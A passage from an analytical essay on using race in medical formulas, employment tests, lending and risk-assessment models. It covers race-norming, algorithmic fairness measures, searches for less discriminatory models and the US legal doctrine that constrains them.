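For white people, adding race never reduced the error by more than 3%. For Black people, better measurements replaced about half of what race contributed in the British data and more than half in the American data. The American estimates appear unstable, because they jumped from 0.9% back to 10.7%. In the British data, race still helped considerably even with the better measurements included, so a developer who deleted it with only these measurements available would lose some accuracy.

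### Benefit or burden

The effect of including race also depends on what the formula is used for. In the cancer studies, a higher score leads to more screening or follow-up, so adding race benefited Black patients by giving them more of this care. The kidney multiplier made Black patients look healthier, which delayed their care. This difference helps explain why people who all want better care for Black patients can disagree about using race as an input.

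Many formulas can help a person in one decision and harm them in another. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, lung function results affect how soon patients get treatment, their doses of chemotherapy, disability benefits, insurance premiums and whether they can work as firefighters. A race-neutral equation may help a Black miner claim compensation but prevent a Black applicant from becoming a firefighter. The effects are reversed for white people. Similarly, a lower estimate of kidney function gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner but may lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear.

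If a hospital used race only where doing so helps Black patients, that would be a racial preference. It would need a different defence from the accuracy argument, because that argument applies whether the result helps or hurts them. Even the accuracy argument might not satisfy a court. A public hospital that puts race into a formula could face strict scrutiny, and more accurate medicine is not one of the two interests that Justice Alito listed in *Callais*.

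### The federal rule on decision tools

American health programmes that receive federal money must follow a rule made in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software, but only if they affect patient care, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has three parts:

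- A health programme must not discriminate by race, sex, age or certain other traits through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses that take any of those traits as an input.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule does not ban race as an input, so a hospital could keep a race-aware cancer formula if it had good evidence that the formula improved care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave programmes until May 2025 to comply, 300 days after the wider regulation took effect. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* links this delay to the added compliance requirements.

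Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only where they dealt with gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in effect.

The rule's scope became less certain on 23 July 2026, when HHS announced that it was ending disparate impact liability under its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, writes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* that one of the deleted provisions allowed programmes to give race special consideration to reach groups they were not serving adequately. LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI, but the regulation that contains section 92.210 takes its specific prohibitions on racial discrimination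 from the Title VI rules. HHS could therefore argue that "discriminate" in section 92.210 now covers only intentional racial discrimination.

On that reading, a hospital would still have to look for formulas that use race as an input, and deleting race would be the easiest way to deal with them. The hospital would not have to look for race-blind formulas that underestimate Black patients' needs, as the cost-based model did.

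## Different scores or cut-offs for different groups

Doctors put race into medical formulas to predict illness more accurately. Employers and lenders can also use race after the prediction, by adjusting people's scores or giving each group its own cut-off, to make the results more equal. American employment offices adjusted job applicants' scores by race in the 1980s, until Congress banned the practice.

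### Race-norming

State employment offices refer job seekers to employers, with technical help from the US Employment Service, a federal agency. About 18 million people a year took the service's tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. The main test was the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which covers reasoning, perception and dexterity.

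Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* explains that by 1980, research had convinced the service that the GATB could help predict performance in almost any job. But on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. If the offices had referred people in order of raw scores, employers would have risked disparate impact suits.

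In 1981 the service gave the offices a new scoring method. A clerk turned an applicant's results into a score for each of five families of jobs, then looked up each score's percentile within the applicant's own group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other" (mostly white and Asian). For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant in the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant in the 62nd and anyone else in the 38th. The offices referred people in order of these percentiles and did not tell employers which group an applicant belonged to.

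This practice, known as race-norming, removed the average gap between the groups, so the offices could refer about the same share of each group. The Justice Department considered it reverse discrimination and threatened to sue. In 1986 the two sides agreed that the service would stop expanding the system until a National Academy of Sciences committee had reviewed it.

### The scientific defence

In 1989, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* found that the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) did not generally underestimate how well Black applicants would do a job, and if anything slightly overestimated it. But the test was a weak guide for everyone, as its correlation with supervisors' ratings was about 0.3. When a test is that weak, many people who fail could have done the job, and more of them come from the groups with lower average scores.

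The committee illustrated this with test results from 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, who took the test after being hired. Using an arbitrary pass mark, it compared the results with their supervisors' ratings.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the test, among good workers | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Passed the test, among poor workers | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
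| Good workers, among those who passed | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

The test is unfair to Black carpenters by the measures in the top two rows. It is generous to them by the measure in the bottom row, because a pass is weaker evidence that a Black carpenter is good at the job. The committee gave priority to the errors in the top row because it thought a test's failings should not fall hardest on groups already burdened by discrimination.

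The committee calculated how large an adjustment would give good workers in each group about the same chance of referral. This adjustment multiplies the gap in average scores by the square of the test's correlation with performance. With a correlation of 0.3, a gap of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.09 standard deviations. A test that correlated more strongly with performance would need a smaller adjustment. The committee slightly preferred race-norming because it is simpler and removes the whole gap. It also wanted employers to receive a second figure, based on the raw score, showing each applicant's chance of doing the job well.

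Gottfredson, who opposed race-norming, objected that the remedy did not match the problem. The test screened out capable low scorers of every race, as the committee stressed, but the adjustment raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and no one else. Because the offices referred people from the top of the list, the adjustment mostly helped Black applicants who had scored fairly well, rather than those the test had misjudged.

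She also reworked the carpenter example. She estimated that an adjustment letting 14 of the 16 good Black carpenters pass would also let 17 of the 29 poor ones pass. The share of good workers among the Black carpenters who passed would then fall from 62% to 45%.

These are serious drawbacks, but they don't show that the committee's calculations were wrong. The committee had to choose between two kinds of unfairness, and Gottfredson's best point is that it presented this political choice as a scientific finding.

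### Why Congress ended it

Most applicants did not know that the offices were adjusting their scores. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes a man named Holman, who took the GATB in Virginia in 1989 when he applied for a job with a paper company. According to a handout he was given, a score of 50 would mean he had scored higher than 49% of test-takers nationwide. In fact, his score compared him only with his own racial group.

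President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990 because he feared it would lead to hiring quotas. The committee's definition of fairness appeared in the bill's legislative history, and some people thought the bill would have required race-norming. When its sponsors tried again in 1991, they accepted a ban on the practice. Section 703(l) of Title VII now forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cut-offs for them or otherwise alter their results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

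Courts have strictly applied the ban on using different scores or cut-offs for different racial groups. According to *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020), the ban applies even when an employer has an otherwise valid affirmative action plan, and it rules out adding a fixed number of points to every Black candidate's score. Courts have been more lenient about sex. They have let an employer require 30 press-ups from men and 14 from women, reasoning that the two standards were equally demanding.

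### Group cut-offs in machine learning

The idea returned in computer science 25 years after the ban. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two measures of fairness that resemble the committee's. Under equal opportunity, people who would succeed have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would fail.

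A decision-maker can meet either standard without retraining its model. The decision-maker needs only each person's score and race, plus past records showing how scores relate to outcomes in each group. To meet the equal opportunity standard, it sets a separate cut-off for each group.

Suppose an employer has 70 jobs and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its model sorts them into a high band, where 80% would succeed, a middle band, where 50% would, and a low band, where 20% would. There are 50 white applicants in the high band, 30 in the middle and 20 in the low band. For Black applicants, the numbers are 20, 30 and 50. Overall, 59 of the white applicants and 41 of the Black applicants would succeed. If the employer hires only some of the people in a band, it chooses them by lot.

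| | One cut-off | Equal opportunity | Equal numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White applicants hired | 50 | 39 | 35 |
| Black applicants hired | 20 | 31 | 35 |
| Expected successes | 56 | 52.7 | 51.5 |
| Chance of a job for a capable white applicant | 68% | 53% | 47% |
| Chance of a job for a capable Black applicant | 39% | 52% | 57% |
| Success rate of white employees | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate of Black employees | 80% | 69% | 67% |

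With one cut-off, the employer hires everyone in the high band. If it hires 35 people from each group instead, 15 white applicants lose jobs they would have had, and 15 Black applicants from the middle band get them. Each swap replaces someone who has an 80% chance of success with someone who has a 50% chance, so 15 swaps reduce the expected number of successes by 4.5. If the aim is to treat capable people alike, 15 is also more swaps than needed, because a capable Black applicant then has a better chance of being hired than a capable white applicant. Equal opportunity, which makes those chances the same, requires about 11 swaps.

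The loss from using different cut-offs depends on how much the people on either side of a cut-off differ. With finer scores, an employer could often swap applicants whose chances differ by a few percentage points rather than 30.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because one cut-off per group usually can't equalise both kinds of error at once. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery. Each group has a lower and an upper cut-off, and people who score between them succeed with some fixed probability. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) shows how strange the results can look in a lending example. Some white applicants have a 50% chance of a loan and some Black applicants a 97.2% chance, and the lender never offers either chance to anyone in the other group. Between the two cut-offs, a better credit score does not improve an applicant's chance.

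### What the cut-offs cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared the profit under each rule with the highest possible profit.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
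| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The lender that maximises profit also uses separate cut-offs, because the same score corresponds to a different risk of default in different groups. A colour-blind rule forbids these separate cut-offs too, but costs the lender only 0.7% of its profit. However, among borrowers who would not default, Black borrowers find it much harder than white borrowers to get a loan under that rule.

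Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear the cost of poor predictions because it can improve them. With one cut-off, the lender has little reason to collect better data on a small group whose good borrowers it can't identify. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve more of that group until its predictions improve. The argument is persuasive when applied to lenders that can get better data, but less so when applied to a small employer that buys its model.

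They also warn against treating their measures as proof of discrimination. One score might rely on a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and another on wealth, which directly affects repayment and is unequal between groups. They show that the two can produce identical statistics on scores, outcomes and race, although many people would call only the first unfair. Unequal error rates are therefore a reason to investigate a model.

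### Why fairness measures conflict

With one cut-off, the employer's Black and white recruits do equally well, but capable Black applicants have a much lower chance of a job. Separate cut-offs reverse the problem. The employer can't escape this by choosing its cut-offs more cleverly, because the figures in each group have to satisfy an equation that Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017:

chance of a job for an unsuitable applicant = (capable ÷ unsuitable applicants) × (failures ÷ successes among those hired) × chance of a job for a capable applicant

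With one cut-off, the share of unsuitable applicants who get a job is 59/41 × 20/80 × 68% = 24% for white applicants and 41/59 × 20/80 × 39% = 7% for Black applicants. The first term depends only on the base rate and is about twice as large for white applicants. If the employer equalises the second term (the ratio of unsuitable to suitable hires) and the third (the share of suitable applicants hired) across the groups, unsuitable white applicants will be about twice as likely to get a job as unsuitable Black applicants. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are the same or the model makes no mistakes.

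Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. The National Academy's committee had already written in 1989 that a test could satisfy both of the committee's ideas of fairness only if it predicted perfectly or the groups did not differ.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants.

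Northpointe's measure suits a judge, who wants to know how likely a defendant with a given rating is to reoffend, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly rated high risk. Courts could narrow the gap that ProPublica found by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but they would then detain some white defendants who posed less risk than Black defendants they released.

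In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) question the base rates because the data record arrests, not crimes. They cite evidence that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. If the groups actually reoffended at the same rate, a model that predicted crime would not face this conflict. But nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so the courts can't check whether they do.

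### Is the cost small?

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used credit scores for Black and white borrowers. Without any constraint, 91% of approved white borrowers and 79% of approved Black borrowers repaid. A method that raised the repayment rate for approved Black borrowers to 91%, and made refusals equally reliable for both groups, reduced overall accuracy only from 88.2% to 86.8%. However, this method equalises the reliability of decisions, as Northpointe did, rather than the chance of approval for applicants who would repay.

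Other results are harder to interpret. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study of mortgages in which almost equalising approval rates reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points overall, but by almost 15 points for Black applicants. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494. The model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so "accuracy" means agreement with those lenders, who may have discriminated. The figures don't show how many of the new borrowers would repay.

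When they made a model trained on the COMPAS data rate the same share of each group as high-risk, its accuracy fell by about 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that these figures overstate the real loss of accuracy because arrests are a biased measure of crime. That is a good reason to distrust the figures, but it does not show that the real loss is small.

### Fixed points and separate cut-offs in court

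The University of Michigan used to rate undergraduate applicants on a 150-point scale, on which 100 points guaranteed admission. It gave 20 points to every applicant from an under-represented minority. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck this down because the university awarded the points automatically instead of considering each applicant individually. A 20-point bonus has the same effect as a cut-off 20 points lower, so a public body that used Hardt and colleagues' method would have faced the same objection even before the 2023 ruling ended most flexible uses of race in admissions.

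Section 703(l) bans separate cut-offs for employment tests at private companies as well. It does not cover lending, but Section 1981 generally forbids a lender to refuse someone a loan that it would have made to a person of another race with the same score, as a lender with separate cut-offs for each race would sometimes do.

### Bent's argument for algorithmic affirmative action

Bent argues that employers may still use race in some hiring models. He imagines an employer that tests a model before using it, finds that it would disadvantage minority applicants, and adds a fairness constraint based on race. (He also considers constraints that use race only in training, which raise different legal questions.)

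He concedes that this looks like disparate treatment. A person has set the model to consider race, and a rejected applicant could prove that race mattered by rerunning the model without the constraint. He also doubts that the employer could rely on the defence in *Ricci*, which requires strong evidence that the employer would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. If the original model predicts performance well, the employer could probably justify it as a business necessity.

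His solution is to treat the constraint as a voluntary affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court allowed such plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* and again in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), subject to three conditions:

- There is an obvious imbalance in a type of job that employers have traditionally segregated.
- The plan does not unnecessarily harm other workers or completely block their advancement.
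- The plan is temporary if it reserves a specific number of places.

Bent would relax the first condition so that an employer could act on a disparity its model was likely to cause, even if its current workforce was balanced.

He then argues that section 703(l) does not apply to a model, because a model is not an "employment related test". Congress used that narrow phrase in 1991 but wrote "employment practice" elsewhere in the same Act, and the debates were about the GATB and similar tests. On his reading, an employer with a valid plan could interview white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75, because grades are not a test.

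The textual point is reasonable, but it does not protect every model. Bent accepts that a city may not give a written exam more weight for white firefighters than for others. A model that receives exam results and weights them differently by race does the same thing. A court could also decide that a screening score serves the same purpose the GATB score once did, in which case separate cut-offs would be illegal however the employer calculated the score.

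### After 2023

Two Supreme Court rulings have undermined most of Bent's constitutional argument. He compared race-aware models to the flexible admissions policy that the Court upheld in *Grutter*, and suggested that a public employer might have a compelling interest in diversity or in not reproducing past discrimination. The 2023 admissions ruling removed most of the support he drew from *Grutter*. Neither interest is among the two that Justice Alito accepted in *Callais*, so a city could not justify using race by pointing to a model's predicted racial gap.

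His argument about private employers has survived better, because *Weber* and *Johnson* still bind the lower courts. A company in a trade that long excluded Black workers, and that still employs few of them, could use his argument to defend a flexible and temporary constraint. But it would be taking a large risk, because *Ames* confirmed that Title VII protects white applicants on the same terms as everyone else, and today's justices might well overrule *Weber* if asked.

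Bent's proposal to relax the first condition is harder to defend, because he supported it with the EEOC's affirmative action guidance, which the agency has since rescinded. An employer with a balanced workforce now has little authority to rely on.

Bent also hoped that judges would tolerate these models because they create no "easily identifiable, visible victims". But by his own account, a rejected applicant who sues can run the model twice to find out whether race decided the outcome. Race-norming was also hard to see, and it ended when the public learned about it.

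## Using race to train and choose a model but not to decide cases

A lender that can't legally set separate cut-offs for Black and white applicants can still look at racial outcomes while it builds its model, then score everyone with the same race-blind formula. Using race only in training is the main compromise between the colour-blind and race-conscious approaches. One method, proposed by Pope and Sydnor, is to average race out. Developers also reweight data, add penalties during training and choose between models.

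### Reweighting, penalties and model choice

Reweighting changes how much each past record counts in training. The hypothetical lender's model receives only an applicant's district. Black applicants default 20% of the time and white applicants 10%. Most Black applicants live in district A, so the model scores A at 18% and B at 12%. Suppose the lender counts each Black default as three-quarters of a record and each white default as one and a half, and slightly adjusts the weights of repaid loans to keep each group's total the same. Both groups then default 15% of the time in the reweighted records, and a model trained on them scores both districts at 15%, so district no longer acts as a proxy for race.

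A penalty changes the goal of training. Developers normally look for the formula with the smallest prediction error, but they can minimise a sum instead:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

λ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses. At zero the gap doesn't matter, and a higher λ means giving up more accuracy to narrow it. Suppose the lender measures error by the average squared difference between scores and outcomes, and the gap by the difference between the two groups' average scores. A λ of 0.025 then narrows the difference between the districts' scores from 6 points to 3, and a λ of 0.05 makes the scores equal.

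The 3-point version would not change anyone's result. District A would score 16.5% and B 13.5%. The lender approves anyone below 15%, so it would still lend to everyone in B and nobody in A. A developer who wants more equal approvals has to penalise the gap in approvals rather than the gap in average scores.

A developer can use race to choose a model without using it in training. The developer trains many models, for example with different inputs or settings, discards the inaccurate ones, and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap on records not used in training. This works only if several models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. For example, two models might each be wrong about 20 of the same 100 applicants, but one might wrongly reject mostly Black applicants while the other's mistakes are spread evenly across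 racial groups.

### How often a better model exists

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that when a model has a racial gap, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists. If a model makes mistakes, another model could make the same number of mistakes about different people, and some of these alternatives would have a smaller gap. They acknowledge that the improvement may be modest, particularly if the original model makes few mistakes.

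*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out how accurate a model has to be before closing the gap must make it less accurate. The result applies to the invented hiring example, where 540 of 1,000 white applicants and 440 of 1,000 Black applicants would do well in the job. A perfect model would pass exactly those people, with a gap of 10 percentage points. Closing that gap would take 100 mistakes, such as passing 100 Black applicants who would not do well. The employer's model, which uses only experience, already makes 600 mistakes, so some way of dividing the applicants has no racial gap and far fewer mistakes.

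But nobody can find that division without knowing in advance who will succeed, and a model whose only input is experience certainly can't. Laufer and colleagues make a similar point. Their result refutes an employer's claim that accuracy always requires a gap, but it does not prove that a usable alternative exists.

Tests on real data are more informative. Laufer and colleagues used the Adult dataset, training models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, sampled up to 100 at random and kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between two groups. They then compared that version with the average of the sampled versions on fresh records, and repeated the search 2,000 times. The table gives the results for samples of 100. Performance is the share of suitable people selected minus a weighted share of unsuitable people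 selected. An asterisk marks a result that chance could explain.

| Type of model | How the versions differed | Change in gap | Change in performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | Resampled training records | −4.5 points | −0.011* |
| Logistic regression | Resampled training records | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Resampled training records | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
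| Random forest | New random starting point | −0.6 points | +0.013 |

On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no statistically significant difference. These were simple random searches, and a developer who also varied the inputs might do better. Still, the results suggest that developers can often narrow the gap without losing accuracy, though often only slightly.

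A careful developer can also miss the least discriminatory model. On the Adult data, the chosen random forest had the smallest gap on new records only 30% to 37% of the time. On the German data the figure was about 1%, the same as picking one of 100 models at random. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a company for testing and rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory.

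Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun took a more exact approach in 2024. They limited the search to simple linear formulas and set ceilings on how often the formula could wrongly approve or wrongly reject. An optimisation program then looks for the formula with the smallest gap within those ceilings. It can either produce a better model or show that no formula of that type does better on the given records, which could help a lender defend itself.

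### When is another model good enough?

Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model because of concerns about discrimination. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The monitor then tested every possible subset of the model's inputs, varied the training settings, and found several models with smaller gaps in approval rates.

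The two sides disagreed about whether these models were good enough. The monitor accepted any model whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the measured performance of Upstart's model, reasoning that Upstart had already tolerated that much uncertainty when it deployed its model. Upstart replied that this approach would reduce accuracy too much and declined to adopt it. The search took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

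The monitor's test is reasonable but not neutral. A model within the margin may still be slightly worse, and a slight loss of accuracy can cost a lender money over many loans. But Upstart could not be sure that its own model was better. Courts have sometimes asked for "equally effective" alternatives and sometimes only for comparably effective ones, so the law does not settle how much loss a lender has to accept.

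A further difficulty is that a court judges the models with hindsight. A plaintiff who has the old records can always devise a rule that gets every past case right, by memorising the answers, and closes the racial gap among later applicants, but that rule would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose asking whether one could reasonably have expected the alternative to be as accurate and significantly less unequal in future. They would use only the data a company had before it deployed the model to decide whether it did wrong, but they see more reason to include later data when deciding what it should do next.

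In lending, the later data are incomplete too, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of the claim that no better model exists. It defines a better model more strictly than Laufer and colleagues do, requiring the alternative to predict at least as well for each group separately.

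### Who has to search

A rejected applicant would struggle to find a better model, because the company has the data, the software and the staff. Black and colleagues want courts to make the search part of the company's defence. Before using a model, the company would have to compare the racial gaps of alternatives, as far as it could at reasonable cost, and adopt a better model if it found one. Otherwise it could not claim that its model was necessary. The researchers argue that this would add little work, since developers already train many versions to find the most accurate one.

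A general duty to search for alternatives has some support in older cases. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, decided in 1971, a federal appeals court held that a practice was necessary only if no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose as well with a smaller racial effect. The Supreme Court moved the question of alternatives to a separate third step in 1975, and Congress put the burden of proving one on the plaintiff in 1991. A few later courts still considered alternatives when they assessed the employer's defence, but a general duty to search would go beyond what most courts have required.

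The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 come closer, because under them, employers that validate a test should look for suitable alternatives with a smaller adverse effect. Rescinding the guidelines, as the EEOC has proposed, would remove this provision as well as the four-fifths rule.

### The technical objection

Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley criticised training-only methods in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). A model trained to narrow the gap between groups, but not given the protected trait as an input, can do so by rewarding other traits that correlate with it. In one experiment, they simulated an employer that hired on work experience alone. On average, the women had less experience and longer hair than the men. A model trained to narrow the hiring gap without sex as an input rewarded long hair, which helped long-haired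 men and hurt short-haired women.

The hypothetical lender can run into the same problem. Reweighting helped when the lender's records left out savings, because district was then standing in for race. Suppose the records include savings, which fully explain the difference in defaults. People with savings default 5% of the time in either district. If the lender applies the same weights as before, its model predicts default rates of 5.3% for savers in A and 7.4% for savers in B, a difference created by the reweighting.

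A strong enough penalty would change decisions as well. Suppose the lender has money for 1,000 loans, and 1,000 applicants have savings, 750 of them white and 250 Black. In district B, 600 of the 650 savers are white. In district A, 600 of the 650 people without savings are Black. If the penalty leads the lender to replace 130 savers from B with 130 non-savers from A, both chosen by lot, the lender could get the same racial balance openly by replacing 110 white savers with 110 Black non-savers.

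| | Savings only | Race-blind model that rewards district A | Separate cut-offs by race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White applicants approved | 750 | 640 | 640 |
| Black applicants approved | 250 | 360 | 360 |
| Expected defaults | 50 | 76 | 72 |
| Black savers refused | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| White non-savers approved | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The race-blind version leads to more defaults for the same result. It also refuses ten creditworthy Black applicants because they live in the mostly white district. Lipton and co-authors conclude that a decision-maker that wants a smaller gap should use group membership openly. This advice is awkward because American law is strictest about open group cut-offs.

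The economists Roland Fryer, Glenn Loury and Tolga Yuret had noticed the same pattern in university admissions in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (2008). A college that wants more minority students but may not consider race shifts weight from academic records to social traits correlated with race. Using data from several selective colleges, they estimated that colleges lose about as much by doing this instead of considering race openly as they would by ignoring admissions test scores. In the longer run, it also weakens the incentive to study, because good results count for less.

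The objection is strongest against heavy penalties. A developer who accepts only equally accurate models has much less room to reward irrelevant traits, although the model with the smallest gap may still rely on them. It helps to know which inputs account for the improvement. A new model that has dropped a proxy is probably fairer to individuals as well as to groups, but one that has started rewarding a postcode may not be.

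### Is it affirmative action?

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat most fairness techniques as affirmative action, and think methods that use race only in training are at risk too. These methods make a model look neutral, but a court may notice the racial goal behind it. If the court then applies strict scrutiny, the developer must show that the method is narrowly tailored, which is hard if it gives up more accuracy than necessary, as the race-blind lender's method does in the table.

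Ho and Xiang look for a defence in the cases on government contracts, including the Richmond case. Courts have sometimes let public bodies favour minority contractors, provided the public body had strong evidence of discrimination in which it had played a part. They like this approach because it gives developers a reason to choose one size of correction over another. For example, if the University of Michigan could have proved that its preferences for alumni's children put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage on average, it might have justified adding 20 points to their scores.

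Later rulings have left public bodies with few other defences. But *Callais* requires the past discrimination to have been unlawful, and preferring alumni's children is generally lawful, so the Michigan example would probably fail today. Ho and Xiang also concede that their defence offers little help to an organisation with no proven discrimination in its own past, such as an agency whose model was trained on another company's biased records.

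Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, disagrees with this analysis and argues that a court should ask whether an employer has discriminated against anyone before asking whether it can justify affirmative action. American law lets organisations be aware of race in many ways, such as by collecting racial data or trying to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Kim thinks a developer who replaces unrepresentative training data or redefines a badly chosen label has removed an unfair obstacle without preferring one group's members over another's. Kim accepts that some other techniques are probably illegal and that many fall in between.

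The argument relies on there being no single correct model. An applicant rejected by the adjusted model can't claim to have lost a place that was his, because the developer could have made many other reasonable choices. Black and colleagues similarly describe choosing a model as a neutral means to a more equal result, but they accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

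That distinction has a practical basis. If an employer used a penalty, a rejected white applicant can ask for the result from one particular model, the one with λ set to zero. If the employer chose among 100 equally accurate models, he might have passed under 60 and failed under 40, and he had no right to any one of them. His position is stronger if the employer replaced a model already in use because of its racial results, since he can then compare his result with the old model's.

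But the lack of a baseline does not settle the question. An employer that picked the model that passes the *fewest* Black applicants out of 100 equally accurate ones would also have classified no individual by race, and a court would surely call that discrimination. Banks and colleagues stress that the current justices treat helpful and hostile uses of race alike, and so fear that courts could condemn even retraining on reweighted data. Kim's argument therefore works only if the law treats an employer's purpose of narrowing a gap differently from a purpose of widening it.

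### When a neutral rule has a racial purpose

Under *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the veterans' preference case described earlier, a rule has a discriminatory purpose only if someone chose it because of its harm to a group. An employer that narrows a racial gap can argue that it wanted to stop rejecting capable Black applicants, and that it accepted but did not want the resulting harm to some white applicants. Its opponents can answer that when the number of interviews is limited, helping one group is the same act as harming the other.

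Judges have disagreed about this in a case over a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the Fairfax County school board dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology and guaranteed places to top pupils from every middle school. The people assessing applications did not know anyone's race, but the board wanted a more diverse intake. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%.

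In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the policy by two votes to one. The majority compared Asian American pupils' share of offers with their share of applications and found that these pupils still did better than average. It also held that wanting to widen access for some groups was not the same as wanting to harm another. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In a dissent joined by Justice Thomas, Justice Alito argued that a neutral policy can be intentional discrimination if officials adopt it to change a school's racial composition.

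The school's policy resembles a training-only model, since officials chose the formula partly for its racial effect and then applied it to everyone without knowing their race. The appeals court's reasoning would protect a public employer that did the same, but Alito's would not. Alito's argument depends on comparing the new policy with the old one, so it applies more easily to an employer replacing a working model than to one choosing its first. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case did not settle the point, because it was not a ruling on the merits.

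In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance for organisations that receive federal money. The guidance, which does not bind courts, is closer to Alito's view. It warns against "unlawful proxies", neutral-sounding criteria that an organisation uses as substitutes for race. Its examples include asking applicants about their "lived experience", or recruiting in particular places, for racial reasons. A lender that favours applicants from district A in order to approve more Black borrowers would be doing roughly what the guidance describes. A lender that drops district from its model because it penalises Black borrowers without improving predictions is harder to classify, because the lender has a racial reason but isn't using a substitute for race.

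The department's 2026 opinion on Title VII is hard to reconcile with a broad version of this rule, because it still lets a plaintiff win by proving that an equally good alternative has a smaller racial effect. An employer that adopts such an alternative voluntarily does so because of the smaller effect. If that reason made the choice illegal, the employer could be liable whether it refused or adopted the alternative.

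### Colorado

A lawsuit in Colorado might have tested some of these questions. In 2024 the state passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI. It required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful unequal effects, in decisions such as hiring and lending. The definition did not cover a company testing its own systems for discrimination, or using a system to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

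xAI, the company that makes the Grok language model, sued on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it brought six constitutional claims, arguing among other things that the law pushed developers to promote the state's views on racial justice and that the diversity exemption wrote discrimination into law.

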